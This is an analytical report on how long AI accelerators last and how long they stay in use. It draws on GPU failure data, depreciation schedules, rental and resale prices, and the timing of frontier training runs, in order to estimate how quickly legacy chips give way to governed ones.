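The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 years of combined service from Titan's 18,688 GPUs and found that their reliability depended on how well they were cooled.

*SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the Titan data, follows 19,319 GPUs until their first serious failure. About 22% of them either had a double-bit memory error (3,093 GPUs) or fell off the bus (1,127). These are the two main errors that could lead to a replacement on Titan, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Averaged over the GPUs' combined time in service, the failure rate is about 4% a year.

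A GPU's position in its cabinet made a large difference to how long it lasted. Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered from below. GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those in the bottom cage, from both kinds of error. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves for the bottom cage as showing more than 95% of GPUs still working after three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions within that cage and above 60% in the highest. Steady losses of 5% every three years would have left about 90% working in every position, so the failure rate in the higher, warmer positions probably rose with age.

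Titan's record is an imperfect guide to modern chips. Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, which suggests that some failures came from faults in design or manufacture. Memory errors made up 73% of the first failures, and Titan's GPUs lacked the spare rows and other safeguards that now keep most such errors from disabling a chip. On Delta's H100s, those safeguards limited the damage from 92% of uncorrectable memory errors. However, newer chips draw more power and so must shed more heat.

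Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, had 27,648 V100s. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues) describes double-bit errors there as rare, although every one ended the job it hit. Summit ran from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to replace the machine's GPUs wholesale.

### The three-year claim

Goedecke also traced the claim that GPUs last one to three years. An article in Tom's Hardware took it from a post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect guessed that a GPU in constant heavy use would last "three years at most". Goedecke thinks the remark came from an interview arranged by Tegus, which pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' technical questions, an arrangement that rewards sounding confident. Later retellings shortened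 the estimate to one to two years, with three as the best case.

For nine in ten chips to fail within three years, as the claim requires, 54% of those still working would have to fail each year. That is about six times the annual rate of roughly 9% derived from the Llama 3 run. Even at 9%, half the chips would last more than seven years.

Companies that run large fleets report much longer lives. Google has described eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These statements are weaker evidence than Delta's records, because Google's statement does not show what fraction of its TPUs last that long, and Amazon may have replaced individual GPUs inside servers it kept.

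A more careful version of the claim is that today's accelerators run hotter, run heavier workloads and sit in denser racks than the machines with good reliability records. Data from Titan support the point about heat, and data from Meta's two clusters support the point about workloads. Memory is also a concern. Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as its A100s, mainly because they have 2.4 times as much memory. But both have the same limit of 512 row repairs. Eight row repairs failed on the H100s within 146 days, while none failed on the A100s in 895 days.

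Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported that unreliable hardware and immature software were still delaying large training runs on these racks, though it judged the delay only slightly longer than for earlier generations. These early problems are weak evidence of how long the chips will last, and the oldest Blackwell chips have been running for only about two years, too short a time to show wear.

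These concerns make a rate well above Delta's plausible. Tripling the top of the interval for Delta's H100s gives 9% a year, so Meta's figure can serve as a pessimistic assumption about replacements, even though it was not derived from replacements. No rate in these records is close to the 54% needed for the three-year claim.

### Survivors after three, five and seven years

If a fraction r of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after n years is (1 − r)^n. The table applies this formula to each rate, including the two that count interruptions and therefore probably overstate permanent failures.

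| Source of the rate | What it counts | Annual rate | Alive after 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delta, A100s | Replacements | 0.4% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Delta, H100s | Replacements | 0.8% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Titan, bottom cage | Failures in the first three years | 1.7% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or their memory | 3.2% | 91% | 85% | 80% |
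| Titan, all cages | First serious failures | 4% | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or their memory | 9.1% | 75% | 62% | 51% |

If 1% to 4% of accelerators fail each year, failure alone would shrink a legacy fleet by 5% to 18% in five years and by 7% to 25% in seven. At recent growth rates, such losses would barely change when governed chips come to dominate frontier compute.

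The seven-year figures are the least certain because they assume that old chips fail no faster than new ones. If 1% of the remaining chips failed in each of the first three years and the rate then doubled every year, reaching 16% in the seventh, about 91% of the original chips would still work after five years, but only 71% after seven.

An owner with spares can keep a fleet running as its original chips fail. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the open language model K2 was trained on 60 GPU servers, with four more in reserve. When a server failed, the team replaced it with a spare and restarted from the last saved state. A reserve of that size, about 7% of the fleet, would cover more than six years of permanent losses at 1% a year but less than two years at 4%.

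Manufacturers also replace chips that fail under warranty, and Nvidia sets criteria for when memory faults justify a return. If the replacement is the same model, the number of legacy chips in service stays the same. A rule could require replacements to be governed chips where compatible ones exist, so that each of these failures would remove a legacy chip. Once production of a model ends and the stock of spares runs out, owners can still salvage working parts from broken servers. Without salvage, losses could be much larger. If 1% of chips failed each year, an owner who scrapped an eight-GPU server whenever one of its chips failed would lose 7.7% of the servers a year.

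Most legacy chips are therefore likely to remain usable until their owners decide that running them no longer pays. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that this will happen well before the five or six years that many companies assume in their accounts.

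## How long owners keep accelerators: depreciation, rental prices and resale

The five or six years in those accounts are the period over which companies depreciate their servers. Most large owners of accelerators use straight-line depreciation, which expenses an equal share of the cost each year. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of GPU servers, for which the owner reports an expense of about $167 million a year over six years or $200 million a year over five. The owner has paid the full $1 billion at the start in either case, so the choice changes only its reported profit and the value of the servers on its books.

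A company that revises its estimate of useful life doesn't change the depreciation it has already recorded, but spreads the remaining value over the new remaining life. If the owner in this example cut the life from six years to five after three years, it would have $500 million left to spread over two years, and the annual expense would rise from $167 million to $250 million.

### The schedules

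None of the large companies reports a separate useful life for accelerators. Their figures cover servers in general, often together with networking equipment, so the same number applies to AI chips and to machines that store files or serve web pages.

| Company | Life of servers in the latest annual report | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for a subset | Cut the subset from six years to five in January 2025 |
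| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most servers and network assets to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Raised servers from four years to six in January 2023 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised servers from four years to six in 2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years for all technology equipment | Raised from five years in January 2023 |

Oracle raised the assumed useful life of its servers from five years to six in its 2025 fiscal year. Nebius, which like CoreWeave mainly rents out accelerators, used a more cautious four years in 2025. CoreWeave's six years is the closest to a figure for AI chips alone, because GPU servers make up so much of its equipment.

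Amazon and Meta changed their depreciation in opposite directions on the same day. Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025 and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion, while Meta's cut depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income. Meta's revision applied to most of its servers and network assets, although The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) presented it as a change for AI infrastructure.

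Only Amazon and Microsoft gave informative reasons. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, credited software that made the company's servers more efficient to operate, according to The Stack's *Meta extends server life again*. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle attributed their extensions to internal assessments of how long their servers last.

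The clearest change in 2026 involved non-AI servers. Meta decided to run some of them for seven years instead of the usual six because memory chips were scarce, according to *Meta to run some servers longer on memory shortage* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report about internal memos. The shortage that limits production of new accelerators also gives owners a reason to keep old machines.

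### The dispute over the schedules

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by overstating how long their equipment lasts. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) reports that Burry considers a replacement cycle of two to three years realistic. If equipment depreciated over six years lasts only three, the charges over those three years cover half its cost, so an understatement of $176 billion corresponds to about $350 billion of equipment.

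Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen them last and stay in use that long. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarizes three further reasons from the research firm Alpine Macro: newer software makes an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at release, inference (running finished models) seldom needs the latest hardware, and Chinese buyers want almost any chip they can get. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also cited software when he defended long lives in November 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft both have a financial interest in how long chips are thought to last.

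*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an article in the investor publication The Footnotes Analyst, finds the companies' estimates not unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the period for which a particular company expects to use an asset, so Amazon and Meta can disagree without either being wrong. Annual depreciation also depends on the expected resale price. A company that plans to sell a $30,000 chip for $15,000 after three years records $5,000 a year in depreciation, the same as a company that keeps the chip for six years and then scraps it. Companies that assume too long a life eventually have to report a loss. When Amazon shortened its schedule, it also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

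Cooper is more concerned that US rules, unlike international rules, do not require a company to depreciate a part separately when it makes up a significant share of an asset's cost. Suppose accelerators make up 60% of a server's cost and last four years, while the rest lasts eight. Separate schedules would charge 20% of the server's cost in each of the first four years, but a single six-year schedule would charge less than 17%. A reasonable life for the whole server can therefore hide a much shorter one for its accelerators.

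In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Columbia accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) reconstructs Meta's fleet from public data to estimate the age of the chips in service. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals and does not rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret. He concludes that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may not pay off.

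He separates four values that the dispute tends to mix up. Book value is the purchase cost minus depreciation so far. Value in use is what the chip will earn in its owner's business, exit value is what a buyer would pay for it, and replacement value is the cost of buying the same computing capability today. When a much better chip comes out, the old one's replacement value can collapse while its value in use stays high, provided it still has paying work. Value in use matters most in deciding when to retire a chip, but outsiders cannot see it.

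Rajgopal wants companies to publish a table of their chips that investors can audit. If the table listed chips by age, it would also show how many legacy chips remain in service, which forecasters now have to infer from prices and scattered remarks.

### Why an accounting life is weak evidence of a retirement date

Microsoft's switch from a four-year to a six-year depreciation schedule changed the expected life of the affected servers without altering the machines. Companies also keep equipment after its schedule runs out. Amazon still had all its A100 servers in February 2026, when the oldest had been running for about five years, the life it now assigns to some of its servers. Meta normally ran the non-AI servers described in its memos for six years, although its accounts assumed at most 5.5.

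Once a chip's book value reaches zero, it adds no depreciation expense, so everything it earns above its running costs counts as reported profit, and its owner is more willing to keep it. Before then, having to report the remaining book value as a loss can discourage an owner from retiring the chip early, though Amazon's $920 million charge shows that companies sometimes accept that loss. Both effects matter less than whether the chip still earns more than it costs to run.

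### When it pays to retire a chip

For an owner with spare power and space, a chip's economic life ends when its hourly revenue, r, no longer exceeds c, its hourly running cost for electricity, space and upkeep. The rule is therefore

keep the old chip while r(old) > c(old).

The old chip's purchase price does not appear in the rule, because the owner has already spent it. Many estimates of a short economic life go wrong by including it. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) describes one by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. Brightman counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of the capital invested in it. By his figures, an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but loses $4,400 in its fourth,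 a return of −34%.

That test shows whether the purchase was profitable, but a chip can fail it and still be worth running. Dividing Brightman's profits by his returns implies that the investment's book value fell from about $26,000 in the second year to $13,000 in the fourth, or $6,700 a year. If the $4,400 loss includes depreciation of that size, the chip was earning about $2,300 a year more than it cost to run, so switching it off would have increased the loss.

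The calculation changes when a data center has no spare power. Each old chip then occupies electrical capacity that a new one could use, so the owner has to compare what the two would earn from the same megawatt. With w for the power each chip needs and k for the hourly cost of buying the new chip, the owner should replace the old chip when

(r(new) − c(new) − k(new)) / w(new) > (r(old) − c(old)) / w(old).

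Princeton CITP makes a similar argument but compares only the revenue that old and new chips generate per kilowatt. This overstates the case for replacement, because the owner already has the old chip but would have to buy the new one.

### A worked example

The example below compares an A100, an H100 and a Blackwell B200 at late-2026 rental prices. The H100 price is $2.74 an hour, the mid-October level of a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The B200 price is $9.52 an hour, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The A100 price, about $1.60 an hour, is a December 2025 price of $1.35 plus this year's increase.

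SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each, and the example uses the same figure for the B200. The example assumes 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and 0.9 for an A100, including their share of the server and cooling. It also assumes that power, space and upkeep together cost 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of the electricity alone. Temple 8 Capital's *The Architecture of the Future* puts the price of a B200 at about $40,000. The example assumes $60,000 for the chip with a server and network connections, which the buyer pays off over five years at 10% interest. It assumes all three chips are rented out around the clock.

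| Chip | Rent per hour | Running cost per hour | Purchase cost per hour | Surplus per hour | Surplus per megawatt per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 (already owned) | $1.60 | $0.36 | – | $1.24 | $12.1 million |
| H100 (already owned) | $2.74 | $0.56 | – | $2.18 | $13.6 million |
| B200 (new) | $9.52 | $0.84 | $1.81 | $6.87 | $28.7 million |

No owner with spare power would retire either of the older chips at these prices. The H100 rents for nearly five times its running cost of 56 cents. If its rent fell 30% a year from October 2026, it would not drop to that cost until early 2031, when the first H100s will be about eight years old. At 40% a year, roughly the pace at which it fell from the 2023 peak to the end of 2025, it would get there around the end of 2029.

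In a full data center, by contrast, replacing H100s with B200s would more than double the annual surplus. That result depends on the B200 keeping its high rent for five years, which is unlikely. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a five-year contract costs 54% as much per hour as a one-month contract for the B200, 60% for the H100 and 80% for the A100. Applying those ratios lowers the surplus per megawatt to $10.3 million for the B200, $6.7 million for the H100 and $9.0 million for the A100. Replacing either older chip with B200s is still profitable, but the gain over the A100 is small enough that a modest error in any assumption could reverse it. Ornn's long-term prices are also analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept.

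Whether to replace a chip depends as much on prices for new chips as on prices for old ones. With H100 rent at $2.74, replacing an H100 with a B200 stops paying once the B200's average rent over its life drops below about $5.90. If a wave of new chips lowered Blackwell rents faster than Hopper rents, owners would therefore have less reason to replace their existing chips.

The table also leaves out the cost of conversion. As Rajgopal notes, new chips may need different buildings, power supplies and cooling. If refitting a site took six months, its owner would lose about $7 million of H100 income per megawatt, nearly half of the first year's gain. The comparison also applies only where power is scarcer than chips. A company that can get only a limited number of Blackwells, and has an empty building with power, will put them there and leave its H100s running.

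### Rental prices through 2026

Before late 2025, most analysts expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell spread. Rents had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025, when Princeton CITP argued that demand for old chips was too weak to support useful lives of five or six years. CITP said that there were too few buyers for old chips relative to Nvidia's sales, that each new generation would arrive before the market had absorbed the last one, and that rents had already fallen to operating cost plus a small margin. It predicted that once Blackwell was widely available, running H100s in data centers short of power would become "untenable at any rental price".

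Blackwell did become widely available, and H100 rents rose. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left. By October 2026 the transaction index was about 30% above the price Princeton CITP had cited, although the two come from different data and may not be fully comparable. The median advertised price was higher still, at $3.53, which shows how far list prices can exceed what customers pay.

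The A100 is a harder test of demand for old chips, since it was already five years old when Princeton CITP wrote. The founder of the price-data company Silicon Data said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15% to 20% since January 2026. Ornn found that customers rented 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March, even though the number on offer had grown by 13%. The spot price, for short-term rental without a commitment, rose 20% over the same period.

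Ornn, which sells price data to companies that trade computing power, attributes part of the A100's appeal to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It does not claim that demand for these models caused the rise in A100 rents. Generating a million output tokens (word fragments) with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cost $0.12 in rent on an A100, compared with $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. These figures assume that every chip is fully busy, and the A100 and H100 results come from different software setups. On an older model that uses all its parameters for every token, the B200 was clearly cheapest.

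The evidence from 2026 contradicts Princeton CITP's prediction and its interpretation of rental prices. If an H100 costs about 56 cents an hour to run, as in the example, even a rental price of $2.10 an hour was nearly four times its running cost. The evidence also contradicts Brightman's figures. An H100 installed in early 2023 was in its fourth year in 2026, when it could earn $24,000 a year in rent against about $5,000 in running costs.

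Part of the price increase came from a shortage that may not last. SemiAnalysis links the shortage to surging demand for AI agents and to a jump in memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or canceled purchases. By late November there were signs of a reversal. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* followed in December. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had returned chips to SpaceX and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11.

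The decline had not clearly reached older chips. In the week to November 28, H100 and H200 rents rose while the B300, Nvidia's more expensive Blackwell chip, fell 5.7%. That is only one week of data, and Princeton CITP's argument about gluts could still be right in a long slump. H100 rents would have to fall by about four-fifths before owners with spare power began switching the chips off.

### Used prices and cloud retirement ages

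Sale prices are harder to find than rents. National Law Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2025 that used H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule leaves half of the cost after three years, so the resale price was somewhat below the value implied by the big companies' accounts and far above the zero implied by a three-year life. Burry's supporters nonetheless treat such losses as evidence of a short life.

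Few used AI chips change hands, so a single shortage or glut can move prices a lot. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that a loose chip is a different product from one in a working rack with power, cooling and network connections. A loose chip's price excludes the value of that setup, which the owner loses by removing the chip but keeps by renting it out again in place.

Cloud companies' withdrawals of old chips are the most direct evidence of when large owners retire them. According to its retirement notices, Microsoft withdrew its K80 and P100 servers in September 2023 and its main V100 servers in September 2025.

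| Chip | Released by Nvidia | Withdrawn by Microsoft | Age of the design | Time on offer at Microsoft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| K80 | 2014 | 2023 | Nearly 9 years | Nearly 7 years |
| P100 | 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years | About 6 years |
| V100 | 2017 | 2025 | About 8 years | About 7.5 years |

Google kept its K80s until 2024, and other providers have kept some old designs even longer. Cape Fear Advisors found that the price lists of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in September 2026 still included chips from 2014 and 2016. In the same month, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, still listed the V100, with prices starting at 5.3 cents an hour. The lowest listing is a poor guide to the usual price (the cheapest H100 was listed at 16 cents), but a V100 rented at 5.3 cents would earn little more than the cost of its electricity.

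The time a cloud company offered a design is a better measure of how long individual chips served than the time from release to withdrawal, because the company installs a design some time after its release. It still overstates the service of chips that Microsoft added later, and a withdrawal does not show what happened to the hardware next. These generations were also much smaller than Hopper and left service before power became so scarce. Seven to nine years after release is therefore a reasonable central estimate for when large clouds will retire today's chips. Sites that run out of power will likely retire them earlier.

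### Where old chips go

Cape Fear Advisors argues that a rack of chips seldom moves once it is running because the scarce asset is the powered and cooled hall around it. When a customer's contract ends, the operator offers the rack to somebody else or to the same customer at a new price, since any rent above the running cost is better than leaving the rack switched off.

Lenders also discourage owners from selling accelerators. CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which rent out accelerators, have financed their GPU servers with loans. Their credit agreements usually let a borrower sell assets in the ordinary course of business but exclude GPU servers from that permission, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The lenders rely on income from rental contracts, which a sale would end. CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to a six-year depreciation schedule that assumes the GPUs have no resale value at the end.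 Until the borrowers repay or renegotiate these loans, their chips will mostly stay in known buildings, although their users may change several times.

Where owners are free to sell, brokers can find buyers. Compute Exchange, a marketplace that Silicon Data's founder also runs, offers used GPUs that it and its partners have refurbished and certified. Smaller clouds rent out old GPUs for less than the large companies charge, and their customers may be researchers, startups or businesses running open-weight models. Princeton CITP points out that a buyer also needs power, cooling and expertise, so many potential buyers are the same companies that have chips to sell.

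Some chips go abroad. Alpine Macro expects buyers in China to keep getting American chips on the black market because Chinese supply lags in quality and quantity. A legacy chip that leaves a regulated cloud this way is still part of the world's stock but is harder to find, so a company's retirement figures can overstate how fast ungoverned computing power disappears.

When newer chips arrive for training, the simplest option for a developer is to keep its old ones and assign them to inference. Inference involves many small jobs that run independently, so a large number of slower chips can replace a few fast ones. Meta might use its older accelerators to rank advertisements, and a cloud company might use its own to answer chatbot queries, for years after those chips last trained a frontier model.

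## Which chips frontier training runs on

Most accelerators stop training frontier models years before their owners retire them. Developers prefer to train their largest models on a big cluster of one recent chip type. Such a cluster is a very small share of the world's stock, so governed chips could do most frontier training while legacy chips still make up most computing power in service.

OpenAI's largest training run so far, for GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang said the hardware was Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). That many Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, less than 1% of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had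 sold by mid-2026.

### Why the largest runs use one recent chip type

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. In each step, groups of chips process different batches of data and then combine their results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that every group has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip holds up the whole cluster.

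Old chips can therefore make a cluster slower. Suppose a developer has 1,000 new chips, each three times as fast as an old one, and adds 1,000 old chips. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the whole cluster runs at the old chips' pace and does the work of 2,000 old chips, whereas the new chips alone would do the work of 3,000. Dividing the work in proportion to speed would raise the total to 4,000, but engineers would then have to split the model and its data unevenly across chips with different memories and links.

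Training's need for memory and fast links also favors recent chips. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 H100s, plus room for intermediate results. Chips that share one model exchange data constantly, so chipmakers have connected larger groups with faster links. Google's Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, comes in groups of up to 9,216 chips with 1.77 petabytes of shared memory (Marini, 2025, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*). Chips from two different families would have to communicate over a slower general-purpose network.

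New chips also do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia reports that GB200 systems trained the largest model in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, three times as fast as Hopper systems, with nearly twice the performance per dollar. If the speedup is per chip, the power figures in the rental example above imply about twice as much training per megawatt. Nvidia has an interest in these numbers, but some customers report similar gains. In Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, Cohere reports a threefold speedup on GB200s, and Thinking Machines Lab reports a twofold speedup on GB300s.

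Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they can increase training compute only with more chips, faster chips or more efficient use of the same chips.

### When old chips leave

Epoch AI has measured the frontier lifespans of past chip designs, from each chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It started with 149 frontier models, each among the ten largest when published, and 14 commercial chip designs used to train at least one of them. Developers trained four of the models on more than one design, and Epoch counted each of those designs.

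A chip design that recently trained a frontier model may well train another, so Epoch excluded any design used to train a frontier model published in the previous seven months. This left twelve designs. Epoch chose seven months because, among designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were no longer than that.

| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
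|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6 to 4.5 years |

Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each chip design from the V100 onward, compared with 2.1 on each older design. The newer designs are the better guide because developers had by then settled on a few designs for industrial-scale training.

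But with only five designs, the median is the lifespan of the third-longest-lived chip, and one more design could shift it by months. Epoch could identify the hardware for only 64 of 88 frontier models (it does not explain how the 88 relate to the 149). It found that 15 of the remaining 24 could not change the result, but the other nine might. Publication also comes weeks or months after training ends, so the lifespans slightly overstate how long the chips were in use.

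The seven-month rule creates a bias in the other direction, because it removes designs still in use, including any that will last unusually long. Hopper may be one of them. Nvidia says OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on systems that included Hopper chips. OpenAI released the model in December 2025, more than three years after the first H100 shipments.

Chips can keep training smaller models for longer. Epoch repeated the analysis for its wider set of notable models and found lifespans of up to 6.5 years among nine designs from the V100 onward. The median fell to 2.1 years, but only because the wider set includes unpopular chips that developers soon abandoned.

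A forecast of the shift to governed chips depends on how long developers keep publishing frontier models trained on the old design after the new one ships. Nvidia first shipped the H100 about 28 months after the A100. With that spacing and a frontier lifespan of 3.9 years for the older chip, the overlap lasts about 19 months. It is longer if the last legacy design is newer when governed chips arrive. Nvidia began shipping the B300 in mid-2025 and Rubin by October 2026, about 15 months later, so the same lifespan would give an overlap of about 32 months. Most frontier training could move to governed chips well before the overlap ends.

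### When new chips enter

New chip designs have taken a little over a year to go from first shipments to use in training a published frontier model. For each design, the table uses Epoch AI's shipment date and the earliest large model known to have been trained on it.

| Chip | First shipments | Early frontier model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A100 | June 2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia), October 2021 | 16 |
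| H100 | By October 2022 | Inflection-2 (Inflection AI), November 2023 | 13 |
| Blackwell, together with Hopper | Late 2024 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 13 |
| Blackwell alone | Late 2024 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 15 |

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Developers may therefore have trained earlier models on each chip without saying so, which would make the true lag shorter. OpenAI has not published the training compute of its two models, so they may not have ranked among the ten largest.

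There is less evidence for other chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google began receiving its TPU v5e in late 2022, and Google released the first Gemini models about a year later. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that Google trained these models on both the v5e and the older TPU v4, but trained the largest, Ultra, on the v4. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes Ironwood as the hardware behind Gemini, including its large-scale training. It was written in November 2025, seven months after Google unveiled Ironwood, but does not specify which Gemini model. Google may be faster to adopt new chips than Nvidia's customers because its model developers help design them.

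Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 capacity equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at one Indiana campus at the end of 2025. It does not identify which Claude models Anthropic trained there.

Most of the lag comes from installing the chips, making them work reliably together, training the model and testing it. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for extra safety testing. A shortage of chips explains little of the lag. Nvidia sold about 200,000 B200s in the last quarter of 2024, roughly twice as many as OpenAI later used for Astra, although they went to many buyers.

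Publication dates make new chips appear to enter use later than they do. Epoch estimates that the Texas site had a capacity of about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025, just enough for Astra's 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI could therefore have begun the run at full size around the turn of the year, about eight months before the release and 13 months after the first Blackwell shipments.

The date when a new chip starts to supply most frontier training compute is harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If the number of large runs stays constant, the latest five months account for half of all the compute used for such models to date, so one developer's move to a new chip can quickly change each chip's share. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, is the largest run whose compute Epoch has been able to estimate.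 Astra's cluster would match that in about six weeks at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed. Blackwell therefore probably supplied most frontier training compute by the time Astra appeared in September 2026, 22 months after the first Blackwell shipments, and may have done so as early as February, 15 months after them. The equivalent range for the H100 is about 13 months (Inflection-2) to 21 months (Meta's Llama 3 405B, in July 2024).

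Blackwell passed half of Nvidia's installed stock after about 11 months, and Hopper after about 18. Measured by publication date, frontier training switched to Blackwell 4 to 11 months after the stock did, and to Hopper between five months before and three months after. If training and testing take about seven months, the runs themselves switched to Blackwell at about the same time as the stock and to Hopper earlier. A reasonable central estimate is that the largest runs switch chips at about the same time as Nvidia's stock, give or take half a year.

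Frontier training probably moves to new chips sooner than the world's stock as a whole, which includes the chips of slower-growing owners. Epoch estimates that Blackwell made up most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025, when it was only about 40% of the world's. That estimate relies partly on assumptions about OpenAI's mix of chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, found contrary evidence. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, still used mainly Hopper chips. But public documentation can lag construction, and IFP itself estimated that installed Blackwell chips had nearly twice the total computing power of installed Hopper chips.

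### How quickly the largest sites change

Epoch AI found that as owners add capacity at the largest data centers, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. When Epoch varied its uncertain estimates in 1,000 simulations, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
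|---|---|---:|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027, projected | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

Colossus 1 grew to 280,000 H100-equivalents after losing the record for largest site, but seven other sites had overtaken it by the end of May 2026. A site can therefore fall from first place to eighth within a year, even with no loss of chips, because newer sites are much larger. SpaceXAI has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

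New chips account for part of this growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for a site's electrical capacity has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing power. The difference implies that computing power per megawatt at the record sites rose by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch derives most of its computing estimates from a site's power and the efficiency of its likely chips, so the two series are not independent.

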